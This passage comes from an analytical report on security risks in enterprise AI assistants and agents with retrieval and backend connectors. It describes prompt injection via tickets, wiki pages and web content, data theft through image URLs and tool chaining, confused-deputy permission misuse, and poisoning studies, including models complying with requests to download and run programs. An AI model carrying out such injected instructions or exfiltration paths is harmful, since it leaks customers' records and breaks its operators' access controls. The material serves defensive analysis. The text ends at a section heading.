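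The same problem becomes more serious when one index holds the data of several customers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) notes that, under normal access control, one customer's accounts learn nothing about another customer's index. A leak requires a failure, such as a misconfigured router or an overly broad index. But companies have practical reasons to build shared indexes. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) explains that separate indexes for each role store every shared passage many times, while a single index saves space but spends much of each search on passages the user isn't allowed to see.

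If passages the user isn't permitted to see are removed after the search, few relevant results may be left. In one database that Arceo and Narsing tested, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in an index of 50,000. Databases that apply the permission filter during the search avoid this loss. A developer whose database filters afterward could be tempted to loosen the filter when the assistant finds nothing.

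Even a correct permission check may rely on old information. Many retrieval layers copy each document's text and list of permitted readers at ingestion. If a manager restricts a page on Monday and the index refreshes on Friday, the assistant can spend four days quoting the page to people who have lost access. Deleted documents can be exposed in the same way. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

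It is also difficult to decide whose permissions should count. The support employee is allowed to read an internal note about an unrepaired fault, but the customer is not. If the system checked only the employee's permissions, it would retrieve the note, and the model could include it in the reply to the customer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns of such leaks in routine tasks like drafting email, and argues that every intended recipient must have access to whatever goes into the output.

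Text the model has already read can also be a risk. Arceo and Narsing point out that earlier text stays in long conversations without a new permission check at each turn. If the support assistant works through its ticket queue in one continuous session, passages it fetched for one customer may still be in its input when it writes to the next.

Finally, an outsider may be able to extract the contents of a corpus by asking questions. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that need only the assistant's ordinary answers, including one in which an agent uses each leaked passage to decide what to ask next. Related membership inference attacks establish whether a particular document is in the corpus. For a support archive, that alone could reveal that a certain company is a customer or has reported a security problem.

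### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its embeddings. Some organisations delete the original text but keep the embeddings, believing this protects privacy because embeddings look like meaningless numbers, but they can still expose the text. In 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token inputs word for word in their most successful test.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the same approach to newer commercial models. It used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The figures below are the shares of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

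| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Many of the inexact reconstructions were still close in meaning. The two studies used different texts and settings, so the lower figures do not show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Elaasar and Lopes tried only one attack, so the table ranks the suppliers' models only for that attack.

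The health-related texts were questions that members of the public might ask, not patient records, and their often repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. The researchers did not measure how often names or account numbers were recovered, which is what a company with a stolen support archive would most want to know. The texts were about one sentence long, whereas the passages in Korn's corpus were about 100 words. A thief would probably recover less of the exact wording of these longer passages, though perhaps enough to tell what they were about.

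Besides the embeddings themselves, all known reconstruction attacks require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Access to commercial models is easy to get because anyone can buy it. If the stolen database also stores the passages as readable text, as it may in order to supply them to the foundation model, the thief doesn't need to reconstruct them. Reconstruction therefore matters most for caches, backups and hosted databases that hold only embeddings. Companies should protect those as carefully as the documents.

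### Why repeated searching increases exposure

Where a fixed retrieval system searches once, an agent may search eight or ten times, and each search is another chance to fetch something harmful. If every search had the same independent probability *p* of returning a planted passage, the probability of meeting at least one in *n* searches would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 5%, exposure is 5% after one search and about 34% after eight. Real searches are not independent. Similar queries tend to return the same passages, which lowers the total exposure, but a planted passage stays in the agent's working memory, where it can steer later searches.

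Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this steering in *KidnapRAG* with an attacker who could only publish documents that the agent might find. The planted text gradually drew the agent away from the user's original question and towards more material that the attacker controlled.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three agents that search many times to write a long report. Text planted on a single web page reached the agents in 57–76% of cases, and planting it more widely raised the range to 66–90%. When the agents did not fetch the text, it never appeared in their reports. Exposure varied partly by chance, because the same agent wrote different queries each time it ran.

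Repeated searching also helps, since an agent that finds a doubtful claim can look for other evidence. Korn tested a single-search system and an agent that could search repeatedly, both using the same foundation model. One carefully written false document per question fooled the single-search system in 81.9% of cases and the agent in 43.8%, counting only questions that each system otherwise answered correctly.

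*ADMIT* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Its fact-checking agent wrote its own queries but still retrieved planted text at least 98% of the time and reached the attacker's verdict in 88% to 94% of cases. The agent did worse than a single search on three of four datasets. The number of planted texts probably explains much of the difference. Korn's agent could compare one false document with many genuine ones, while *ADMIT* used five planted passages against an agent that read five per search. For agents that search in rounds, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends measuring an attacker's strength by how many entries he can plant per round.

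Korn's encouraging result applies to misinformation but is little evidence about prompt injection. Genuine passages can outweigh a false claim by contradicting it. But an agent that has read nine genuine wiki pages and one hidden command has found no evidence against the command, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys it once. Extra searches mostly give the agent more chances to encounter such a command.

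Search queries can also leak information. If the support assistant searches the public web as well as the wiki, it may put details from a private ticket or an internal page into a query that an outside company receives and records. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark that Gurung and colleagues built to study this kind of leak. Its 1,001 research tasks require an agent to combine private company documents with public web pages. The more searches a task takes, the more pieces of the private documents an observer may be able to collect and put together.

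## What access to Jira, Salesforce and other backend systems contributes

A hostile ticket or a planted wiki page can mislead the support assistant's model. Connectors make this more serious because they let a misled model open customers' records, change them or send them to someone else. The possible damage depends on the connectors' permissions and on what the backend systems check before acting.

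### Whose authority the agent uses

Some agents work inside a session that a person has already opened, so the backend system receives their requests under that person's login. Assistants built into a business system often work this way, and so do agents that operate a web browser. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents controlling a screen bypass the permission controls on programming interfaces. A browser may also hold open sessions with many services, so an agent working there can reach far more than Salesforce.

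With OAuth, the agent receives a token instead of the person's login. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the standard as a way for an outside application to obtain limited access, either on behalf of the data's owner or for itself. The token's scopes set the limits, but a scope can be very broad. According to Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned*, two scopes matter for an outside agent. One gives access to the MCP servers, and the other lets the agent renew its access without asking the user again. Neither narrows the permissions the agent inherits from the user.

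Salesforce therefore advises customers to design permissions for the agent, starting from a list of what it needs to do. That is difficult when an employee authorises the connection, because she may need the permissions the company would like to remove. The company would have to restrict the agent separately, for example by limiting which tools it can call.

A service account belongs to no individual. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* describes such an account for Salesforce's own agents. It has no password, and administrators assign its permissions. According to an answer on Trailhead, Salesforce's training and community site, agents working inside a company use the logged-in person's permissions, but agents in public chat and email use the agent account for everyone because nobody has logged in.

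Suppose the support employee can read every customer account and edit contact details and notes, but cannot issue refunds. If malicious instructions in a ticket misdirected the assistant, the damage would depend on how the company had connected the assistant to its backend systems.

| Connection | What the assistant could read | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's browser session | Every customer account, plus anything else she is signed in to, such as her email | Whatever she could change by hand in any of those services |
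| An OAuth token for Salesforce | Every customer account, but nothing outside Salesforce | Contact details and notes |
| A service account shared with the billing team | Every customer account and the billing records | Contact details, notes and refunds |

The service account is dangerous in this example because the company gave it the permissions of two teams. An account that could read only contract levels would be safer than the employee's token. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, lists two other advantages of giving an agent its own credentials: the agent's actions appear in the logs under its own name, and unattended work doesn't fail silently when someone's token expires. But the company must also control what the agent does for each person. ServiceNow notes that its access lists control who can start an agent but not what the agent does afterwards.

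### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy, which David C applied to language models, comes from a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident. Customers who used Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own system directory, so that it could collect usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

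The compiler's code had been correct until the engineers added the extra permission, and Hardy did not blame it. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company but could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. To misuse the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, and he had none.

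The support assistant is in a similar position, since it uses the employee's permissions to act on text the customer wrote. Suppose a ticket leads the model to request another customer's record from Salesforce. The request carries a valid token, and Salesforce returns the record after confirming that the employee may open it. The permission check has worked correctly, but it doesn't cover the ticket that prompted the request.

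*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for a person who has logged in. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of accounts and resources, a confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*

In one example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work and uses its own permissions to answer her.

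A mismatch of this kind can expose information even without an attacker. *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an entry in Atlassian's issue tracker, concerns an automation set to act as the user who triggered it. The automation's Rovo assistant still posted a link to a wiki page that the user could not open. When the user asked the same assistant in chat, it correctly left the page out. Atlassian replied that the automation's behavior was intended, because automations must be able to run with no user present and so use the permissions of the account that connected them. It turned the report into a feature request.

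Microsoft takes a stricter approach in its AI development toolkit, where a task can use only the permissions that the user and the agent both hold:

allowed = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent)

This rule would stop the salary query but not the hostile ticket, because the support employee and the assistant can both access every customer's record. The ticket's author lacks that authority, but has no Salesforce account and doesn't appear in the formula.

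The company would need to limit the assistant to the customer whose ticket is open. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such limits are hard to set in advance. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs write access to that issue's comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it may have read untrusted content that could influence which permissions are chosen.

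### Reading, writing and sending

Access control traditionally judges each request separately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent allowed to read a confidential document and to send outside messages can leak the document without exceeding either permission. A company assessing a connector therefore needs to consider its permissions to read, write and send both separately and together.

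Reading a record copies it into the model's input, but no one outside the company has it yet. Writing changes the company's records, though the company may be able to restore them. Sending gives data to someone else, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access cannot recall what the recipient already has. A single tool call can both write and send, for example when the assistant posts a reply on a Jira ticket.

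In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to communicate externally. The support assistant needs all three to answer tickets. Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. Current models resist more often than those of mid-2025, so any particular attempt is less likely to succeed, but theft remains possible when all three ingredients are present.

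Outbound channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as one, even if the request only loads an image. A chat answer usually contains only the image's address, and the reader's browser fetches the image from there. If a misled model puts private data into the address, the browser sends that data to the server's owner when it displays the answer. A link can leak data in the same way when someone clicks it. Many chat and email programs also fetch linked pages automatically to show a preview, so the data can leak without a click.

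Draft mode may not prevent such a leak. If the employee's screen loads outside images automatically, the data may leave before she starts reading the draft.

Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found similar leaks. He reported that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. A company can block outside images without losing much, but blocking replies to customers would end the service.

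*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission system that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. An honest reply and a reply containing someone else's contract can go through the same tool to the same address, so the system has to allow both or block both. To tell them apart, the company has to examine the reply itself.

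### Harm without an outbound channel

An attacker can also cause harm without stealing data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that his three ingredients cover only data theft and called some of the other risks "even nastier". He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which broadens the third ingredient to include changing state, such as altering a record or making a payment.

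Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The support assistant in sending mode breaks this rule.

The rule is less convincing for an agent that reads untrusted content and changes records but sees no private data. For example, if an assistant only sorts tickets and has no connection to Salesforce, a hostile ticket might still lead it to close other customers' tickets. Meta could reasonably count the ticket queue as a sensitive system, but a developer who thought only about private data might consider the design safe. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only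 the permissions a task needs.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent with broad write access to financial systems. An injection makes the agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared technical account. The company loses money even if no confidential information leaks.

A misdirected support assistant could change a contract level, close a complaint or replace the email address on an account. Changing the address could also expose data, because the company's ordinary billing software might send the next invoice to the new address.

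Such changes can be hard to trace. According to another entry in Atlassian's issue tracker, *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, the issue's history attributes an agent's edit to the user who invoked the agent. An investigator cannot tell from that history whether a person or an agent chose the new value. A company using Salesforce must turn on field history tracking to see what changed. Without the old value, staff may be unable to restore a record even if they know it is wrong.

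### Permissions that have gone stale

A permission can become invalid between the time a system checks it and the time an agent uses it. Suppose the support employee starts the assistant at nine and her manager moves her to another team at eleven. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three points at which the company could check her permissions.

If the company checks an employee's permissions only at the start of a task, the agent may keep opening customer records for the rest of the day after she loses access. Checking at every retrieval would prevent this, but it might interrupt a task halfway and leave changes that need to be reversed. If the company checks only before delivering the result, it can withhold the result from her, but the agent has already read the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in long chains of agents,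 a change of permissions during a task must interrupt the agents.

An agent's speed makes delays in revocation more costly. Some services accept a token until its expiry time, even if someone has revoked it. An analysis by Parakhin, which *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites, finds that the number of unauthorised operations then grows in proportion to

*v* × *TTL*

where *v* is the rate at which the agent works and *TTL* is the token's lifetime. If a revoked token has ten minutes left, a person making one request a minute could make 10 more requests. An agent making two a second could make 1,200. Parakhin's alternative limits the number of operations rather than the time, so a faster agent gains nothing.

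A token can also keep working after its purpose has ended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay, and notes that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. Even when the purpose still holds, the permission may already have been used. Suppose an agent is permitted to issue one refund, and the connection times out before the agent learns whether the refund went through. If the agent retries under the same permission, the customer may be paid twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends recording which operations have already used or reserved part of a shared limit.

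The facts behind an action can also change after a program checks them, so that it acts on an old result. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 realistic tasks to study this flaw in agents. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes, and combining the check and the action into one tool. Together, these countermeasures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

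Shorter token lifetimes reduce some of these risks, but South notes that long tasks may outlive the first token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that if the agent repeatedly asks people to approve its access, they may grant a broad permanent approval to stop the interruptions. Many applications instead use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who obtains a usable refresh token may be able to do the same until someone revokes it.

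### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The tokens belonged to connections with Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The activity began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's original account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials.

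The intruder queried support cases as well as accounts, users and sales opportunities. Customers sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so a thief who can read old cases can find passwords to enter and change other systems.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. On 28 August, Google added that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

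The failure was in protecting the connector's credentials. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the tokens. Larsen and colleagues attribute the data theft to the compromised tokens and say it did not stem from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The intruders held Drift's credentials and did not need to mislead it, so Drift was not a confused deputy, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

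Van Tuyl (2026) uses the case in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* to argue that most risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar security failures. The argument fits this theft, since a sales tool without AI could have lost its tokens in the same way. But AI assistants need access to many systems to be useful, and Van Tuyl observes that each deployment tends to create or depend on more accounts and tokens.

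Google advised customers to check their logs for the "Drift connection user", which suggests that a company's Drift connection ran under one designated account. Salesforce's current per-employee tokens would limit someone who stole one to a single employee's permissions, but at the invented software company even one employee's permissions cover every customer's account.

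## How the risks compound when the parts are joined

A company could examine and approve the support assistant's model, wiki search and connectors separately, and still run an assistant that leaks customer records. Even if every part of an application passes a security check on its own, the parts may not pass the same check once they are joined. They may well pass, but someone has to examine the combination to find out.

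### A rule with several preconditions

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the claim in mathematical form. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for combining them. Each rule has a set of preconditions and a set of effects. It fires only when all its preconditions are present, and it then adds its effects to the system's capabilities. The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything the rules can eventually add to it. To compute it, one starts with *C*₀ = *A* and repeats the following step until nothing new appears:

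*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {effects of every rule whose preconditions all lie in *C*ᵢ}

The analyst also names the forbidden outcomes. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

For the support assistant, Willison's three ingredients of data theft become three capabilities: reading outside text (*o*), reading private records (*r*) and sending data out (*s*). The forbidden outcome is a leak caused by an outsider (*L*), and there is one rule:

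{*o*, *r*, *s*} → {*L*}

| Starting set | Closure | What it means for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {*o*, *r*} | {*o*, *r*} | A hostile ticket can mislead it, but it cannot send a record anywhere |
| {*o*, *s*} | {*o*, *s*} | A hostile ticket can make it send a message, but it has no private records to put in one |
| {*r*, *s*} | {*r*, *s*} | It can send records, but no stranger's text reaches it |
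| {*o*, *r*, *s*} | {*o*, *r*, *s*, *L*} | The rule fires, and an outsider can cause a leak |

A system can safely have any two of the three capabilities, but not all three. Suppose one team at the software company builds an assistant that reads tickets (*o*) and Salesforce records (*r*) but sends nothing, while another team builds an agent that reads the same records (*r*) and emails renewal notices (*s*). Both sets, {*o*, *r*} and {*r*, *s*}, pass. If the company lets the first agent call the second, the joined system has all three capabilities and fails. Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets is not always safe. An analyst who wrote only rules with a single precondition would never find such a failure, because under those rules the joined system could reach only what one of its halves could already reach.

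Whether a combination is safe depends on which outcomes the analyst forbids. In the table, "safe" means that an outsider cannot cause a leak, although an agent with *r* and *s* could still email one customer's contract to another by mistake. If the forbidden outcome is a falsified record instead of a leak, the pair of outside text and permission to write is already unsafe. The closure also omits the effects of any rule the analyst did not think to write down.

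Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, proposes listing the smallest unsafe sets in advance and checking each new combination against the list. The check is fast, but computing a complete list can be very slow for large systems. For theft through the support assistant, the list has one entry, {*o*, *r*, *s*}.

### The older result on joining secure systems

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such failures for decades. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that systems that each keep secrets from their public users can reveal some of those secrets once connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example.

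System A receives and sends any number of secret signals. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then whether the number of secret signals so far was odd or even. An observer who hears "odd" learns nothing about the secret signals A received, because A also sends secret signals of its own, and one more of those would have changed the answer. System B does the same, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of announcing it. Each system is secure by the definition that Brackin and colleagues use, under which a public observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

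Now an engineer connects A and B so that each receives the other's secret signals, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every signal that passes between them. If no secret signals arrive from outside, their counts must agree. An observer who hears "odd" from one and "even" from the other therefore knows that someone outside sent at least one secret signal. Neither system could reveal this alone. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

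Some security properties survive joining. Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter one, restrictiveness, which requires among other things that a secret input not affect how a system responds to the next public input. Systems that have this property keep it when connected. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found that properties of this kind generally survive when one system feeds the next in a chain, but generally not when output also flows back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, the property in the 1988 paper's title, survives joining if there is no feedback.

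An agent's loop is a form of feedback, whereas a RAG system that searches only once is closer to a chain. The comparison is only suggestive, because these proofs concern machines whose behaviour is specified exactly, and a language model's behaviour is not. Removing the loop would not make the support assistant safe, because a fixed sequence that read a ticket, looked up a record and sent a reply would still combine all three ingredients of data theft.

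None of these theorems shows how often joined systems fail in practice. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Rules with several preconditions are therefore common in ordinary work. However, the figure counts dependencies between tools, and Spera says it is not evidence of any actual safety incident.

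### Counting the paths

A path for data theft consists of one untrusted source, one store of private data and one outbound channel. If the agent can combine them freely, the number of paths is the product of the three counts. Suppose the software company's expanded assistant can read 4 untrusted sources, including tickets and web pages, open 5 data stores, including Salesforce and the contract archive, and use 3 outbound channels. There are then 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 paths.

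How much risk another connector adds depends on how many of these three roles it fills. An email connector fills all three, because it brings in messages from strangers, gives access to a private mailbox and can send messages out.

| New connector | Paths afterwards | Paths added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data store only | 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 | 12 |
| An untrusted source only | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 | 15 |
| An outbound channel only | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 20 |
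| Email, which is all three | 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 | 60 |

A reviewer who examined the email connector alone would see only one of the 60 paths that email adds, because the other 59 pass through at least one part that the company already had. On one of those paths, a hostile email leads the assistant to a Salesforce record.

One connector can both bring in untrusted content and send data out, which is easy to overlook. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the security company Snyk in which an agent could use two MCP servers, one to fetch web pages and one to convert files. A fetched page contained a hidden instruction. The agent then read a local file with the second server and sent the contents out through the first, and each call was an ordinary use of its tool.

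In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that assemble such a path from several non-malicious servers. The attacker in their model cannot compromise any server and does not need to know which ones the victim has installed. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers from public platforms and judged that 1,062 of the tools, on 370 (27%) of the servers, could be used in such an attack. The 27% does not measure the share of companies at risk, which depends on which servers a company connects to the same agent and what permissions it grants them.

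The number of paths is also a poor measure of danger by itself, because some paths may lead to data that nobody wants and others may be blocked. Many paths share a part, so a defender can remove several by closing that part. For example, closing one of the original three outbound channels would remove the 20 paths that use it, out of 60.

### Multiplying the probabilities

For any one path, an attack has to succeed at every stage. Suppose someone has planted a hidden instruction in the company's wiki. The figures here are invented. The retrieval layer returns the planted passage for 20% of requests, the model obeys it in 2% of the cases where it reads it, and the outbound channel that the instruction needs is open half the time. The probability that a single request leads to a theft is

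0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.002

or one in 500. If 1,000 requests were independent of one another, the probability of at least one theft would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

A company might accept the risk if it looked only at the per-request figure, but probably would not if it expected 1,000 such requests a week.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate is measured on attacks that got through the earlier stages. The 2% must be the rate at which the model follows instructions in text that the retrieval layer has returned. When an attacker rewrites a passage so that searches find it, the model may follow the instruction in it more or less often, so a tester who pastes attacks straight into the model's input could measure the wrong rate.

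The 86% has a weaker basis because it depends on requests being independent, and requests to the same assistant share a model, a wiki and a configuration. For example, the company has probably either blocked an outbound channel for all 1,000 requests or left it open for all of them. If there is a 50% chance that it is open, the risk per request is 0.004 when it is open and zero when it is blocked. Similarly, a particular planted text may work on the model nearly always or never. The table keeps the average risk at 0.002 per request and changes only which factors stay fixed across requests.

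| What stays the same for all 1,000 requests | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of thefts if any are possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86% | 2 |
| Whether the channel is open | 49% | 4 |
| Whether the channel is open and whether the text works on the model | 1% | 200 |

The expected number of thefts is two in every row. Dependence between requests lowers the chance of at least one theft but raises the chance of a long series of thefts. The same per-request figure can therefore mean an 86% risk of theft or a 1% risk, so a company that knows only that figure knows little about its chance of a week without theft.

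Attackers make the calculation even harder. An attacker whose first text fails can write another, which brings the odds back towards those in the first row. One success can also raise the odds of the next, for instance if it leaves instructions that the assistant reads in later sessions. Spera treats dependence as normal when rules share earlier steps, and leaves calculating the probabilities for such systems as an open problem.

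An added part can also stop an attack. Suppose the company requires an employee to approve every outgoing message, and employees catch nine leaks out of ten. The risk per request falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, and the chance of at least one theft in 1,000 independent requests falls from 86% to about 18%. A new part reduces the risk if every attack has to get past it, as with approval of all outgoing messages. It raises the risk if it gives attackers another route, as an email connector usually does. Zheng and colleagues found a protective layer when they tested running software. The web transport underneath MCP kept a weakness in how the specification handles sessions from causing a failure.

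It would be unwise to rely on the number of stages alone to stop an attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known attacks by date and finds that they grew from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five in 2024. The first with five was Morris II, an experimental worm that entered through email, remained in a database of messages that a retrieval layer searched, and copied itself onward. These attacks show that a capable attacker can complete five stages. Additional stages may still help defenders, because a record of successful attacks leaves out the long ones that failed.

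### Agent add-ons that pass separately

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often parts that pass checks separately form a risky combination. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code for an agent. A scanner checked each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of these.

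The scanner found a forbidden combination within 869 of the add-ons. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25%, the two add-ons together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. The most common combination, present in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, was reading files and sending data over the network.

Most of these hits were false alarms. The scanner searched for patterns in descriptions as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as access to credentials. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 200 hits, each made up of a pair and one forbidden combination. Two AI models gave opinions on each hit, and one person then made the final judgement. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).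 Relying on one person who had seen the models' opinions may have influenced the result.

The 18.2% applies to hits, and a single pair can produce several. If a pair's hits are either all real or all false, an estimated 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky. This is a better guide to the risk than 22.25%, which mainly reflects how readily the scanner raises an alarm. Even at 4%, someone who picked ten add-ons at random from those that passed could expect about two risky pairs, because ten add-ons form 45 pairs. The number may differ for real users, because people do not choose add-ons at random and the researchers examined every possible pair rather than the sets that users had installed.

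Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use such a combination. They gave agents a pair of add-ons and directly asked them to download and run a program, one of the forbidden combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps in all nine of its trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the ninth. The researchers tested six models from other developers without real tools, and these complied fully in anywhere from one to all nine trials. A company that changed its model but kept the same add-ons could therefore get a very different result.

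A further test showed that the add-ons had not caused the compliance. The researchers repeated the request to the six other models, varying which add-ons were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair. In separate trials on Claude models, hidden instructions produced no forbidden tool calls in 27 attempts. The study is good evidence that checks on single add-ons miss risky combinations, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could exploit those combinations, since the models misbehaved mostly when someone openly asked them to.

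### Protocols that meet at a bridge

Zheng and colleagues looked for the same problem in MCP and four other protocols, which set the rules for how agents communicate with tools, code editors or one another. They translated the written specifications into formal models and ran a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of steps up to a set limit. For each security obligation, such as "delegation must not increase an agent's authority", the program searched for a counterexample, meaning a sequence that would violate the obligation.

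The researchers then built eight models, each joining two protocols, or two copies of the same one, through a bridge (software that carries data between them). They checked 43 security obligations across these models. The program found counterexamples to 30 of them and, within its limits, none to the other 13.

One model used a bridge to join MCP to A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate work to each other. In the counterexample, MCP's software let harmful text in a tool result pass uncleaned to the bridge. The bridge then delegated work to an agent with more authority than anyone had originally granted it, which A2A allowed because it sets no limit on passing authority onward. Neither protocol's records covered the whole sequence, because the bridge lay outside both.

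Zheng and colleagues say that their results do not estimate prevalence, so 30 out of 43 should not be read as a 70% failure rate for deployed systems. They derived the obligations from their own security framework, and some have no counterpart in the protocols' texts. Their models represent what happens after harmful text has influenced an agent, but do not estimate how often a language model would obey it. They reproduced some of the failures in joined systems in real software, but where no production bridge existed, the evidence comes only from the models.

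The study is also not a clear example of secure parts failing when joined, because none of the five protocols passed all of the researchers' checks separately. The example of MCP and A2A depends on a gap in each, and repairing either gap might have prevented that failure. The joined models show the consequence of these gaps, an increase in authority that an engineer studying MCP or A2A alone would not have seen.

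Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for security at the bridge. In the earlier *AgentRFC*, two of the same researchers, Zheng and Zhang (2026), proposed filling this gap by requiring that each protocol's security properties still hold when shared software joins the protocols. For the support assistant, one such property would be that text in a Jira ticket can never cause a look-up of another customer's Salesforce record. Only the host has access to both the ticket and the look-up, so the company that runs it must enforce this property.

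## Documented weaknesses in Salesforce, Atlassian and Microsoft assistants

Many companies use an assistant that Salesforce, Atlassian or Microsoft has already connected to their records instead of building their own. The vendor runs the host and decides how text from one source can affect an action in another. Between June 2025 and September 2026, security companies published at least six ways to steal data through Salesforce's Agentforce, Atlassian's Rovo or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each attack combined the three ingredients Willison had identified, which are untrusted content, access to private data and an outbound channel.

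### Salesforce Agentforce

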